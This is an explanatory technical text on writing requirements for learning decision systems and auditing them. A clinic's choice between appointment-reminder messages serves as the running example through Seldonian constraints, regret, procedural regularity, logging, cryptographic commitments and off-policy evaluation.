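Two models of similar accuracy could fail very differently. One COMPAS property is that more misdemeanours should not lower a person's predicted risk of reoffending. A neural network violated this in about 620 distinct cases on average, and a decision tree never did. When the number of prior offences rose instead, the tree had 90 violations and the network averaged less than one. Their accuracies were 74% and 72%.

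No model violated the other six properties, but for four of them this was because the models almost ignored the feature in question. A model that gives everyone the same answer would pass every property of this type. Auditors can guard against this by also requiring the output to change in some cases where it should.

A relation is also only somebody's expectation, and if that expectation is wrong, it produces false alarms. There is some evidence that the violations in the landing game reflected real weaknesses. Christakis and colleagues trained ten policies normally and ten with extra practice from starting positions that had caused violations. In ten paired comparisons, the policies with extra practice had fewer violations in eight and the same number in two, and their best score was higher in nine.

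### Probabilities and average outcomes

The clinic could also limit the probabilities, for example by requiring that each message keep a probability of at least 0.05. This ensures that data on both messages keep arriving, and an auditor can prove a breach from a single logged probability. However, the clinic could satisfy this requirement by tossing a fair coin forever and never using what it learned.

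A requirement on average outcomes addresses this more directly. If Y is 1 when a patient attends and 0 otherwise, the clause "at least 65% of patients attend" becomes E[Y] ≥ 0.65, averaging over the clinic's patients and the rule's random choices. A rule that sends B with probability p gives an average attendance of 0.60 + 0.10p, so it complies when p is at least 0.5.

Checking an average takes many patients, because even after 100 the observed attendance rate is accurate only to within about nine percentage points. An average can also improve for the wrong reasons. The clinic could raise attendance by refusing to book people who often miss appointments, or it could reach 65% with 85% attendance in one half of its patients and 45% in the other. Setting separate requirements for each group helps with the second problem, as does comparing groups with a measure such as the impact ratio, which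 divides one group's selection rate by another's.

### Constraints that hold with a stated confidence

A clinic that learns a new rule from data wants to know before using it whether it will meet the average. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, propose requiring this of the learning algorithm:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the training data, a is the algorithm, and a(D) is the rule it produces. The function g measures undesirable behaviour and is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable. For the clinic, g could be 0.65 minus the new rule's true attendance rate, with δ set at 0.05.

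The probability refers to the data, since a particular rule either reaches 65% or doesn't. If the clinic collected fresh data many times and ran the algorithm each time, at most 5% of the resulting rules would fall short. The requirement therefore applies to the learning procedure, and one bad rule doesn't prove a breach. An auditor has to examine how the algorithm works or run it on many data sets.

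According to UMass' *AI Safety*, a web page about the same work, an algorithm that had to be certain of never causing harm could never act, so the requirement does not demand certainty.

Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that meet such constraints Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. Their basic version works as follows:

1. The user defines g and chooses δ. The user has to be able to recognise bad behaviour but doesn't need to know which rules cause it.
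2. The algorithm splits the data into two parts. In one of their examples, 20% is for choosing a rule and 80% for testing it.
3. Using the first part, the algorithm picks a single candidate that it predicts will perform well and pass the test.
4. Using the second part, it calculates an upper bound on the candidate's g that holds with confidence 1 − δ.
5. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the organisation can keep its existing rule.

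The split is necessary because a candidate chosen for looking safe on some data will naturally look safe when tested on the same data.

The strictest version computes the bound with Hoeffding's inequality, which adds b√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) to the average in the test data, where m is the number of test records and b is the range of possible values. Suppose the clinic is considering sending message B to everyone, and 70% of the test patients randomly assigned message B attended. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 65%, the clinic needs m = 600, because √(ln 20/1,200) is just under 0.05. Student's t-test, a standard method that assumes averages follow a bell curve, needs only about 230 patients. Its guarantee is approximate, so Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use it "quasi-Seldonian".

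The gap can be much larger. In a made-up hiring problem, the Hoeffding version needed data on around 300,000 past applicants before it returned a solution more often than not, while the t-test version needed around 10,000.

### Grades and insulin

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting early university grades from nine entrance exams. They defined unfairness as a gap of more than 0.05 grade points between the average prediction errors for men and for women. Three standard methods had gaps of 0.27 or 0.28, predicting grades too high for men and too low for women. Three t-test versions of the new algorithm had gaps of 0.01 to 0.03, but their predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

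They retrained the algorithm once for each student, leaving that student out, and it returned a solution all 43,303 times. Any two of these training sets are almost identical, so as evidence these runs are much closer to one success than to 43,303 independent ones.

The better evidence comes from a related task, predicting whether a student's grade average would reach 3.0. The experiment used 250 training sets of each size and five definitions of fairness. The Seldonian algorithms broke the fairness constraint less than 5% of the time in every setting, but with little data they often returned no solution or a less accurate one. Two existing methods for fair classification broke the constraints in some settings, including on small data sets under the fairness definitions they were designed for.

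The experiment closest to the clinic's problem concerned insulin dosing. People with type 1 diabetes often calculate a dose before a meal by dividing the grams of carbohydrate by a personal ratio, then adding a correction for their current blood sugar. For a meal with 60 grams, a ratio of 10 gives 6 units and a ratio of 8.5 gives about 7. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar.

Thomas and colleagues used a detailed simulator of one adult. They started with a range of settings that a doctor might propose and gave the algorithm 27 narrower ranges as candidates. The algorithm could make a change only with 95% confidence that the change would not increase a measure of low blood sugar. With so few candidates, it could test all of them on all the data, provided that each bound's chance of error was limited to 0.05/28.

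In 200 trials, the algorithm never made low blood sugar more common, and it could find improvements with one to five months of data. A comparison algorithm without the constraint often did make it more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues present this as a demonstration and say that neither algorithm is ready for clinical use.

Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm satisfies every constraint of this kind if it always returns "No Solution Found". They also say that the method can't prevent harms the user never thought of. The guarantee covers only one batch of data, which is a further problem for adaptive systems. A clinic that updated its rule every week with δ = 0.05 could adopt two or three unacceptable rules a year (52 × 0.05 = 2.6) while meeting the constraint at every update.

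### Requirements that no reward can express

Developers often state their aims as a reward, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and have software maximise the expected total. The insulin comparison shows that software with limited data can score poorly on the reward it is meant to maximise. Some requirements cannot be expressed as a reward, even with unlimited data.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The designer names a set of acceptable deterministic policies. A reward expresses that set if all the acceptable policies have the same expected total reward and every other policy has a lower one. In one of the paper's examples, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No reward that depends only on the robot's position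 and action can express this requirement.

To see why, suppose new and returning patients are equally common, and the clinic must send everyone the same message, either A or B. A reward assigns a number to each of the four combinations of message and patient type. The values of the two acceptable policies have the same total as those of the two unacceptable policies (A to new patients and B to returning ones, or the reverse), because each pair of policies uses each of the four numbers once. So no reward can make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones.

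Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They applied it to random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. The environments were tiny, so the exact proportions are weak evidence about real systems.

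Rewards are particularly unsuited to requiring randomness. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that the best policies under a Markovian reward are always those that stick to some set of permitted actions in each state. If rock, paper and scissors are all permitted, always playing rock is as good as playing each with equal probability, so no Markovian reward can make the random policy the only best one. The same is true of the port inspector's coin toss.

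Some of these limits have workarounds. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that adding information to the state can resolve one of the counterexamples. For instance, the clinic's software could store its last message and be rewarded for repeating it. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that several rewards used together can pick out every set of deterministic policies apart from some degenerate ones. But a requirement to treat patients alike is much easier to write as a relation between runs.

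### Regret against the best single action

A minimum attendance rate has to come from somewhere. If the clinic doesn't know how well either message works, 65% may be impossible or far too easy. Regret avoids this by comparing the system with an alternative on the same patients. Let u_t(a) be the result that action a would have had in round t, and let a_t be the action the system took. After T rounds, regret against the best single action is:

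R = (1/T) × [max over a of Σ u_t(a) − Σ u_t(a_t)]

Suppose we could somehow know what both messages would have done for the first four patients in the clinic's log and a fifth:

| Patient | Result with A | Result with B | Sent | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | A | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | A | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | B | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | B | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | B | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | | 3 |

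Always sending B would have brought in four patients, and the software brought in three, so its regret is (4 − 3)/5 = 0.2. Choosing the better message for each patient separately would have brought in all five, but no procedure could do that without knowing the results in advance.

The clause could require regret to be at most 0.02 after 5,000 patients. This suits a system that has to learn, because it allows early mistakes as long as they become rare enough. Thompson sampling should usually pass. Tossing a coin forever would fail, with a regret of about 0.05. The procedure that can get stuck on message A after two patients would have a regret of about 0.10 whenever it got stuck, so this clause catches a fault that is hard to catch with a list of correct actions.

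To check the clause on a real log, an auditor has to estimate the two totals with the help of the logged probabilities.

Low regret means only that no single action would have done much better. Suppose half the clinic's patients are new, with 80% attending after A and 50% after B, and half are returning, with 40% and 90%. Overall, A still works for 60% and B for 70%. Sending B to everyone has no regret in the long run, but sending A to new patients and B to returning ones would raise attendance to 85%. The remedy is to compare the system with a larger collection of rules. (Swap regret, which some studies of pricing algorithms call calibrated regret, considers replacing each action with another wherever the system used it, and is a stricter measure too.)

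Regret also doesn't depend on who bears the losses while the system learns. If the software sends A to 200 of 1,000 patients, about 20 appointments are lost and regret is about 0.02, whether the 200 were the first to arrive, a random selection, or everyone who speaks little English. In a system that sets insulin doses, a severe episode in the first week could barely change the average over a thousand otherwise uneventful days. A specification that limits regret therefore needs a separate limit on harm wherever a single mistake can be serious.

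The formula also treats the rounds as fixed, so it doesn't suit a bug-fixing agent, whose actions change its later inputs.

### Applying the announced rule to everyone

People affected by a random choice may care less about its average results than about whether it was made honestly. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of someone picked for a tax audit or a search who wonders whether the rule chose them or an official did so on a whim. The paper defines procedural regularity as making decisions under announced rules that are applied consistently in each case.

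For a system that learns, the requirement is p_t(a) = F(a | h_t, x_t) for every decision t, where F is the announced procedure, h_t is the history so far, x_t is the input, and p_t(a) is the probability the system actually used. The clinic's clause would be "The software uses Thompson sampling, starting with no data, and updates after every patient."

An auditor with the full history can recalculate each probability. All four in the clinic's log are correct. If line 4 had read 0.80 instead of 0.70, it would have been a breach, whichever message the patient got. Two identical patients can still have different probabilities, because consistency here applies to the learning procedure.

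Publishing the source code isn't enough for an audit. Kroll and colleagues point out that a machine-learning system's code shows how it learns but not the rule it learned from the data. The auditor also needs to know that nobody repeated the random draw until it gave the answer they wanted. This requires records made at the time or a cryptographic proof that the clinic followed the procedure.

A bad procedure can meet this requirement, as the one that gets stuck on message A would. Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity does not show that a policy is good, and they discuss separate techniques for substantive requirements such as avoiding discrimination. Kim (2017) replies in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes often lie in wider social processes and not in the code. This is a good reason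 to check outcomes as well, but it doesn't weaken the narrower case for procedural regularity, since a lottery that officials can secretly rerun is unfair whatever its average results.

### Choosing a form

There is no standard method for choosing between these requirements. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, say that developers of machine-learning systems still need a systematic way to work out requirements, and they propose using failures to find alternatives. The clinic would benefit from combining several forms. For example, the opt-out clause would stop low-regret software from messaging people who had opted out, and the regret clause would rule out a coin toss that met the other requirements.

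| Form | Situation it suits | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Some actions are wrong whatever their results | One logged action, or the probabilities of all actions |
| Relation between runs | Nobody knows the right answer, but people know how it should change with the input | Repeated queries to a system that isn't updating |
| Limit on probabilities | The system must stay unpredictable or keep gathering data | Logged probabilities |
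| Average outcome | Results matter over many cases, and someone can justify a target | Outcomes for many cases |
| Constraint with confidence 1 − δ | An organisation is replacing a tolerable rule, and a worse one would do harm | Test data kept apart from the choice of rule, and the algorithm's design |
| Regret against the best single action | The system must learn, early mistakes are cheap, and nobody can set a target in advance | Estimates of what each action would have achieved |
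| Procedural regularity | People need assurance that nobody interfered or made exceptions | The announced procedure, the full history and proof of the random draws |

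## What the system must record to be auditable

An auditor can recalculate every probability in the clinic's four-line log, but only because the example is unusually tidy. Every message reached its patient, every result arrived before the next patient came up, and no member of staff stepped in. A real log needs more columns. A full entry for patient 4 might look like this:

| Field | Question it answers | Entry for patient 4 |
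|---|---|---|
| Input as the system saw it | What did the software know? | age 29, first visit |
| Options available | What could it have done? | A or B |
| Action probability | How likely was each option? | A 0.30, B 0.70 |
| Action chosen | What did the software select? | B |
| Action carried out | What did the patient get? | B, delivered 3 March |
| Outcome and its delay | What followed, and when did the software learn of it? | missed, recorded 17 March |
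| Model version | Which code was running? | version 1.3 |
| Internal state or memory | What had the software learned by then? | A: 1 success, 1 failure; B: 1 success, 0 failures |
| Random seed | How did the draw come out? | seed 8812, which gives 0.41 |
| Human overrides | Did anyone change the decision? | no |

A seed is the starting number software uses to compute its random numbers, so anyone with the seed can compute them again. Here the random number was 0.41, below B's probability of 0.70, so the software sent B.

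*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes such a log from the Oralytics toothbrushing trial. The team saved inputs, actions, rewards, probabilities, seeds and code versions. Trella and colleagues later used the trial's data to simulate 72 participants and re-run the trial on them, to test whether the software's apparent learning was due to chance.

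### What each gap costs

The system must record the input the software used, even if it was wrong or out of date. In Oralytics, if a participant had not opened the app, their phone kept following an old schedule of prompts. For days after the schedule's first, the software had filled in the last brushing score it knew, and for days after the first two weeks it had used a probability of 0.5. An analyst who looked up how well the participant brushed that week could calculate a probability that the software never used.

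Without the list of options, an auditor can mistake a restriction for a preference. If message B existed only in English, patients who read only Spanish would always get A, and the software would seem to have learned that A suits them.

The log must record when each outcome arrived, because a system can learn only from outcomes it has received. In the clinic's log, A's probability rose to 0.67 for patient 2 because patient 1 had attended. If patient 1's appointment had been three weeks away, the correct probability for patient 2 would have been 0.50. An auditor who had the outcome without its date would expect 0.67 and wrongly report a breach. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) describes the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that records each decision when it happens and attaches the outcome later.

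The system must record whether each chosen action was delivered, because some may not be. During the Oralytics trial, a program that passed on the software's choices stopped waiting too early and sent some participants' phones a blank schedule. A log of choices alone would have listed prompts that nobody received. The team recorded which participants and decision times the fault affected so that analysts could allow for it.

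Staff can also change a decision. Suppose the software picks message A for 1,000 patients, 60% of whom would attend if they received it. Receptionists switch 200 of them to B because they seem likely to miss their appointments. If only 30% of those 200 would have attended after A, the other 800 attend 67.5% of the time. A log of only the delivered messages would then overstate A's attendance rate by 7.5 percentage points.

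Even a log that records the outcome can leave out details an auditor needs. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, collected logs of language models working in simulated environments, including a shopping site. In one run the task was to buy a purple men's shirt in extra small. The model bought a shirt from a listing that offered neither the colour nor the size, and the site scored the purchase 0.727 out of 1. The log didn't include the components of that score, so Liu and colleagues could not say what had earned the credit. The Oralytics team, by contrast, kept the raw sensor data used to calculate each reward.

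### When the interface replaces an action

Another of Liu and colleagues' runs took place in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The model had to put an apple in a garbage can and was already standing at the can. At step 6 it wrote "go to garbagecan 1." with a full stop. The game accepts only commands from a current list, which had 29 entries at that point, and it never offers travel to the place where the player already is. The program between the model and the game therefore looked for a substitute:

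1. It looked for an exact match and found none.
2. It looked for a partial match at the start of each command and found none.
3. It counted shared words. "Go to cabinet 1" shared "go" and "to" with the model's text, and "move apple 2 to garbagecan 1" shared "to" and "garbagecan".
4. Because the scores tied, it kept whichever command came first in the list, which was "go to cabinet 1".

The model ended up at the cabinet, went back to the can at step 7 and threw the apple away at step 8. The full stop prevented "1." from matching "1", but the two commands would have tied even without it, because both would have gained a shared word. The main cause was that the model had output a move the game did not allow.

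The log recorded "go to cabinet 1" as the action and kept the model's own words only as supplementary text. An auditor needs both, because someone who saw only the executed command might think the model had carried the apple away for no reason, while someone who saw only the model's words might think the game had sent it to the wrong place. Liu and colleagues could explain the substitution because the log also listed the permitted commands in their original order.

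The replacement makes the action probability hard to calculate too. The probability of an executed action a is a sum over every text u that the model might have written:

P(a) = Σ P(model writes u) × P(interface turns u into a)

Suppose the model had a 90% chance of writing the line about the garbage can and a 1% chance of writing "go to cabinet 1". The interface turns both into a trip to the cabinet, so the probability of that trip was at least 91%. Nobody can calculate the exact figure, because that would mean adding up the probabilities of every text the model might write that leads to the same trip. For the standard estimation methods they tested, Liu and colleagues therefore used the probability of the model writing the executed command, which in this example would be 1%. Making the model pick from the numbered list of permitted commands would avoid the problem, because software can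 easily record a probability for each of the 29 commands.

### Reproducing an action or its probability

An auditor may want to reproduce the message that patient 4 got, or only the 0.70 probability behind it. Reproducing the probability requires the input, the options, the code version and the internal state. Reproducing the message also requires the seed and software that gives identical results every time it runs. Gonuguntla found that language models often do not give identical results.

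By reproducing the probability, an auditor can check that the clinic used Thompson sampling, but not that nobody tampered with the draw. An employee who wanted patient 4 to get message A could repeat the draw until A came up, and the log would show a plausible entry, "A, probability 0.30". An auditor could detect this by recalculating the draw from a seed fixed beforehand.

Both tasks are harder when a system keeps learning, because its internal state keeps changing. The clinic can save its four counts at every decision, or save the starting state and every change to it, in order. Trella and colleagues recommend saving every update to the decision rule along with the data used for it. Those data can differ from the data collected. Oralytics, for example, stored malformed records without learning from them. Trella and colleagues also warn that changing the code during a trial can make old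 probabilities difficult to reconstruct, which is a good reason to store the probabilities as well as the inputs used to compute them.

Corrections can also cause errors in an audit. Suppose a receptionist marks patient 1 as having attended, then changes this to "missed" a week later. The software had already used 0.67 for patient 2, but anyone recalculating from the corrected log would get 0.33. The log should keep the original entry and add the correction with its date.

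### Committing to a rule beforehand

An auditor also needs to know that the clinic didn't rewrite its log or choose its seeds to suit itself. Kroll and colleagues recommend cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. A commitment is a short string computed from a file. Nobody can work out the file from the string, and the owner can't later produce a different file that fits it. For the clinic, the procedure could go as follows:

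1. The clinic writes its learning procedure as a program that computes all its random numbers from seeds.
2. It publishes a dated commitment to the program, the starting counts and a secret random number.
3. After that date, an outside source publishes another random number. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs one such service.
4. For each patient, the program computes a seed from the secret number, the outside number and an appointment number that the clinic can't change.
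5. The clinic publishes commitments to the patient's details, the counts the program used and the message it chose. When an outcome arrives, the clinic commits to that and to the new counts.
6. If someone challenges a decision, the clinic opens the relevant commitments for an auditor, who reruns the program and compares the results.

Kroll and colleagues describe this for a fixed policy, and the commitments to the counts extend it to a system that learns. Without the outside number, the clinic could try thousands of secret numbers and commit to one that gave certain patients the message it wanted. It could also manipulate the results by changing the order of its decisions, so it may have to commit to the order as well. Kroll and colleagues mention a real case of such cheating, in which an employee of an American lottery association installed software on the computer that made the draws and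 used it to buy winning tickets.

If the clinic doesn't want to reveal patients' details even to an auditor, it can replace step 6 with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program, applied to the committed input, gives the committed message, without revealing any of the three. *ZKBoost* (2026) similarly proves that a committed model was trained on committed data by a stated algorithm. The clinic can protect a history of updates with less computation by chaining its entries. Each entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a system that does this for every update to a language model.

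### What proofs and secure hardware cost

The clinic's rule is a formula with four counts, so proofs about it should take fairly little computation. Proofs about language models take far more. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that an existing method took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens (words or parts of words), about 1,560 times the 0.095 seconds the model took to produce its response on the same machine. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one small training step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Checking a finished proof takes seconds at most. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed four vendors and found none that sold such proofs.

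*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reduces the work of proving by covering only a random sample of the computation. The provider commits in advance to the model, its hidden prompts and its rule for making random choices. For a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, one proof took 450 seconds on a graphics processor. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every response and still pass. Song argues that the usual ways of saving money, such as switching to a cheaper model, affect far more than half of the computation. Lowering this tolerance to 10% requires 6.6 times as many samples.

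Secure hardware is much faster. A trusted execution environment is part of a processor that other software on the machine cannot read or alter. The chip signs a fingerprint of the program it has loaded, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for. Bicakci (2026) proposes this in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* for a funding agency that wants to keep its scoring guide secret. The agency publishes fingerprints of its approved model, guide and prompt in advance. For each application, the secure environment signs a record that links those fingerprints to the application and its score. An auditor can then check an appeal without the applicant seeing the guide.

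*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead of secure graphics processors at under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. *Attestable Audits* (2025) estimates that a complete auditing system, which nobody had yet built, would run about five times slower than normal. Trust is a bigger concern than overhead, because auditors must rely on the chip's manufacturer and, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, designers have given up resistance to physical attacks in exchange for speed. That is a weakness when the company under audit keeps the machine in its own building.

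An auditor who is allowed to see the model, inputs and seeds can avoid most of these costs by rerunning a sample of decisions.

### What a valid proof leaves open

The procedure that gets stuck on message A could have a flawless set of proofs. Bicakci warns that secure hardware will certify a bad scoring guide as readily as a good one. Proofs also don't detect false inputs. If receptionists mark absent patients as having attended, a proof confirms only that the software learned correctly from false data. Song's scheme explicitly excludes checking whether the information a model gets from outside tools is true.

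The log may also be missing entries. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) points out that a tamper-evident log protects the events in it, but something else must ensure that every relevant event is recorded. The clinic could send some messages without logging them. An auditor could look for these by comparing the log with a record the clinic doesn't control, such as the phone company's list of texts. The comparison would also reveal messages that the software chose but nobody sent.

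### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants but probably not software that sends appointment reminders. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* says these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input behind each match, and the people who verified the result.

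Article 12 doesn't mention action probabilities, available options, seeds or internal states. It does require traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". A regulator could argue that a system that randomises is not traceable without a record of its action probabilities, but the text doesn't settle this. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs cover inputs, outputs, versions and errors but not how people delegated work to the system or supervised it.

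Article 19, reproduced on activemind.legal, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. A 2026 amendment moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

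### Privacy and storage

Six months can be too short a time to keep the log of a system that learns. Recalculating a probability from scratch requires every outcome since the software started, so deleting the oldest entries makes all the later ones harder to check. But those entries contain health information, and the risk of a leak grows the longer the clinic keeps them.

The clinic can avoid most of this conflict by saving its four counts before it deletes anything, because past patients affect later probabilities only through those counts. An auditor should check the counts before the deletion, since nobody can check them afterwards. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a cryptographic record-keeping system that hides the contents of records, prevents backdating and makes deletions accountable.

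Leaving out sensitive fields is riskier. The clinic's software ignores age, so an auditor can reproduce every decision without it. But without ages, nobody could check whether older patients got the worse message more often. Storing an age band in a separate file that only the auditor can link to the log would allow that check while exposing less about patients.

Storage costs the clinic almost nothing. A full copy of a language model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 140 gigabytes, so daily copies would take about 51 terabytes a year. A company whose updates change only a small add-on to the model can save just the add-on. If it needs to save more space, it should discard only data it can recompute, which excludes records such as the exact text given to the model and the action actually taken.

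## Estimating from logs how a different rule would have performed

Requirements on average outcomes and on regret both depend on unobserved results, such as how many patients would have come if all of them had received message B. A log can often provide a good estimate of these results. Suppose the clinic's software follows a fixed rule that sends A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, whoever the patient is. Of the first 1,000 patients, 900 received A and 100 received B, and 70 of those who received B attended. The clinic wants to know the attendance rate under the rule "always send B".

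Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) describes how content platforms use it to screen new recommendation systems before trying them on live users. An auditor can use it to check a claim without asking the clinic to run an experiment.

### Weighting records by their action probabilities

The standard method gives each record a weight, which is the probability of the logged action under the new rule divided by its probability under the logging rule. It then averages the weighted outcomes:

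V̂ = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ × π_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π_log(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, and it goes back to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. For "always B", a record with B has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and a record with A has a weight of 0, so the estimate is 70 × 10/1,000 = 0.70.

The method works because each patient's expected contribution to the total equals the result that message B would have had, even though the log contains that result for only one patient in ten. Suppose B would bring a patient in. The software sends B with probability 0.1, in which case the patient adds 10 to the total, and otherwise the patient adds nothing, so the expected contribution is 0.1 × 10 = 1. A patient for whom B would fail adds 0 either way.

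In general, the logging probability cancels. If μ(a, x) is the average outcome of action a for input x, the expected contribution of a record with input x is:

Σₐ π_log(a | x) × [π_new(a | x) / π_log(a | x)] × μ(a, x) = Σₐ π_new(a | x) × μ(a, x)

The right-hand side is the new rule's average outcome for that input, so the estimate is unbiased. This holds only if the logging rule had some chance of taking every action the new rule might take, and if its choice depended on nothing relevant beyond the recorded input.

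Unbiased estimates can still be imprecise. Here the standard error is √((0.7/0.1 − 0.7²)/1,000), or about 0.081, so a 95% interval runs from 0.54 to 0.86. A direct trial that sent B to 1,000 patients would have a standard error of 0.014. (These figures assume that the logging rule stayed fixed, since a rule that learns makes later probabilities depend on earlier outcomes.)

### Self-normalised and doubly robust estimates

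Much of that imprecision comes from chance variation in how many patients get B. If 110 patients had got B and 77 had attended, B's attendance rate would still have been 70%, but the estimate would have been 77%. In a log of ten patients where two got B and both attended, the estimate would be 200%.

The self-normalised version divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

V̂ = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

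For "always B", this is the attendance rate among patients who got B. Its standard error is 0.046, and it cannot exceed 100%. It usually has a small bias, though, which shrinks as the log grows.

The doubly robust version begins with a prediction q(x, a) of each action's outcome, then uses the weighted records to correct it:

V̂ = (1/n) × Σ [Σₐ π_new(a | xᵢ) q(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ(yᵢ − q(xᵢ, aᵢ))]

Suppose the clinic's model predicts that 65% of patients will attend after B. Of the 100 patients who got B, 70 attended, 5 more than predicted. The correction is 5 × 10/1,000 = 0.05, which raises the estimate from 0.65 to 0.70.

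| Patients sent B | Attended | Inverse-probability | Self-normalised | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 63 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.695 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 110 | 77 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.705 |

The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the action probabilities or the model is right. Correct probabilities ensure that the correction removes the model's errors on average, while a correct model makes the corrections average zero whatever the weights. If both are wrong, the estimate can be biased. When the log contains the true probabilities, a poor model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

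A good model helps most when inputs predict outcomes well. If B works for 50% of new patients and 90% of returning ones, a model that predicts these rates correctly reduces the standard error from 0.046 to 0.042. The reduction is small because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 100 results for B.

Effective sample size expresses that limit as a number of records:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

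The effective sample size for "always B" is 1,000²/10,000 = 100. For a rule that tosses a fair coin between the messages, it is 360, because that rule is closer to the logging rule and its estimate also uses the A records. The calculation doesn't include outcomes, so it gives only a rough guide to precision, but an auditor can do it before looking at any results.

### When the logging rule never took an action

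A rule's support is the set of actions it had some chance of taking. If the clinic had never sent B, any attendance rate from 0 to 1 under "always B" would be consistent with the log. The inverse-probability estimate would be 0, because every record would have a weight of 0.

A partial gap is easier to miss. Suppose the clinic sent A to all 1,000 patients, 600 attended, and the new rule tosses a fair coin between A and B. Every record has a weight of 0.5, so the inverse-probability estimate is 0.30. The true figure is 0.65, but the log alone is consistent with any value from 0.30 to 0.80. The self-normalised estimate is 0.60, which looks reasonable but is only A's attendance rate. A doubly robust estimate depends on the model's untested prediction for B.

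The average weight can reveal a lack of full support. With full support it should be close to 1, and here it is 0.5. If the log lists the probabilities of all the options, an auditor can also check directly for options that the new rule could choose but the logged rule gave zero probability.

Some commercial systems never randomise, because showing customers unpopular items is costly. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for systems that show each user a ranked list. Even when the list is fixed, the user's clicks vary, so the method weights each clicked item by the probability that the user would click it under the new rule, divided by the probability under the old one. In one of the paper's examples, a user clicks the third item 20% of the time in the logged list and would click it 48% of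 the time under the new rule, so its weight is 2.4.

This approach relies on randomness in users' clicks instead of in the system's choices, which requires further assumptions. Every item that might be clicked under the new rule must have had some chance of being clicked under the old one. What happens after a click, such as a purchase, must not depend on the item's position or the rest of the list. This second assumption fails if a top position attracts casual clicks that seldom lead to a purchase. The analyst also has to estimate click probabilities for lists that no user has seen.

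In simulations with six items and 500 to 4,000 records, the method had lower squared error at every log size than three baselines that weighted records by the probabilities of whole lists, top sections of lists, or single positions. Its error was still lower when purchases depended somewhat on neighbouring items. When the logging rule randomised for most users, the single-position baseline did about as well as the method.

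Tanaka and colleagues also used KuaiRec, a data set from a video app with an almost complete record of how much of each video each user watched. The new method again had the lowest error, but its estimates were noticeably biased because each list had room for only six of the ten videos. The viewing data were real but the clicks were simulated, so the test provides little evidence of how well anyone could estimate real click probabilities.

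Another remedy is to combine a site's log with logs from similar sites that tried other actions, as Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2025) do in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*. A clinic that only sent A could use results for B from three other clinics. The method uses a model to adjust for differences between sites. Its estimates are unbiased if the model gets those differences right, even if the model's predictions are all too high by the same amount.

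They tested it on KuaiRec with 30 videos and ten simulated sites. With one record per video at the site of interest, its squared error was 6.79 times lower than that of the best baseline, a prediction model trained on that site alone. The sites differed in their mix of users and their logging rules, but a given user responded to a given video the same way at every site. Real clinics may differ in ways that the recorded inputs don't capture.

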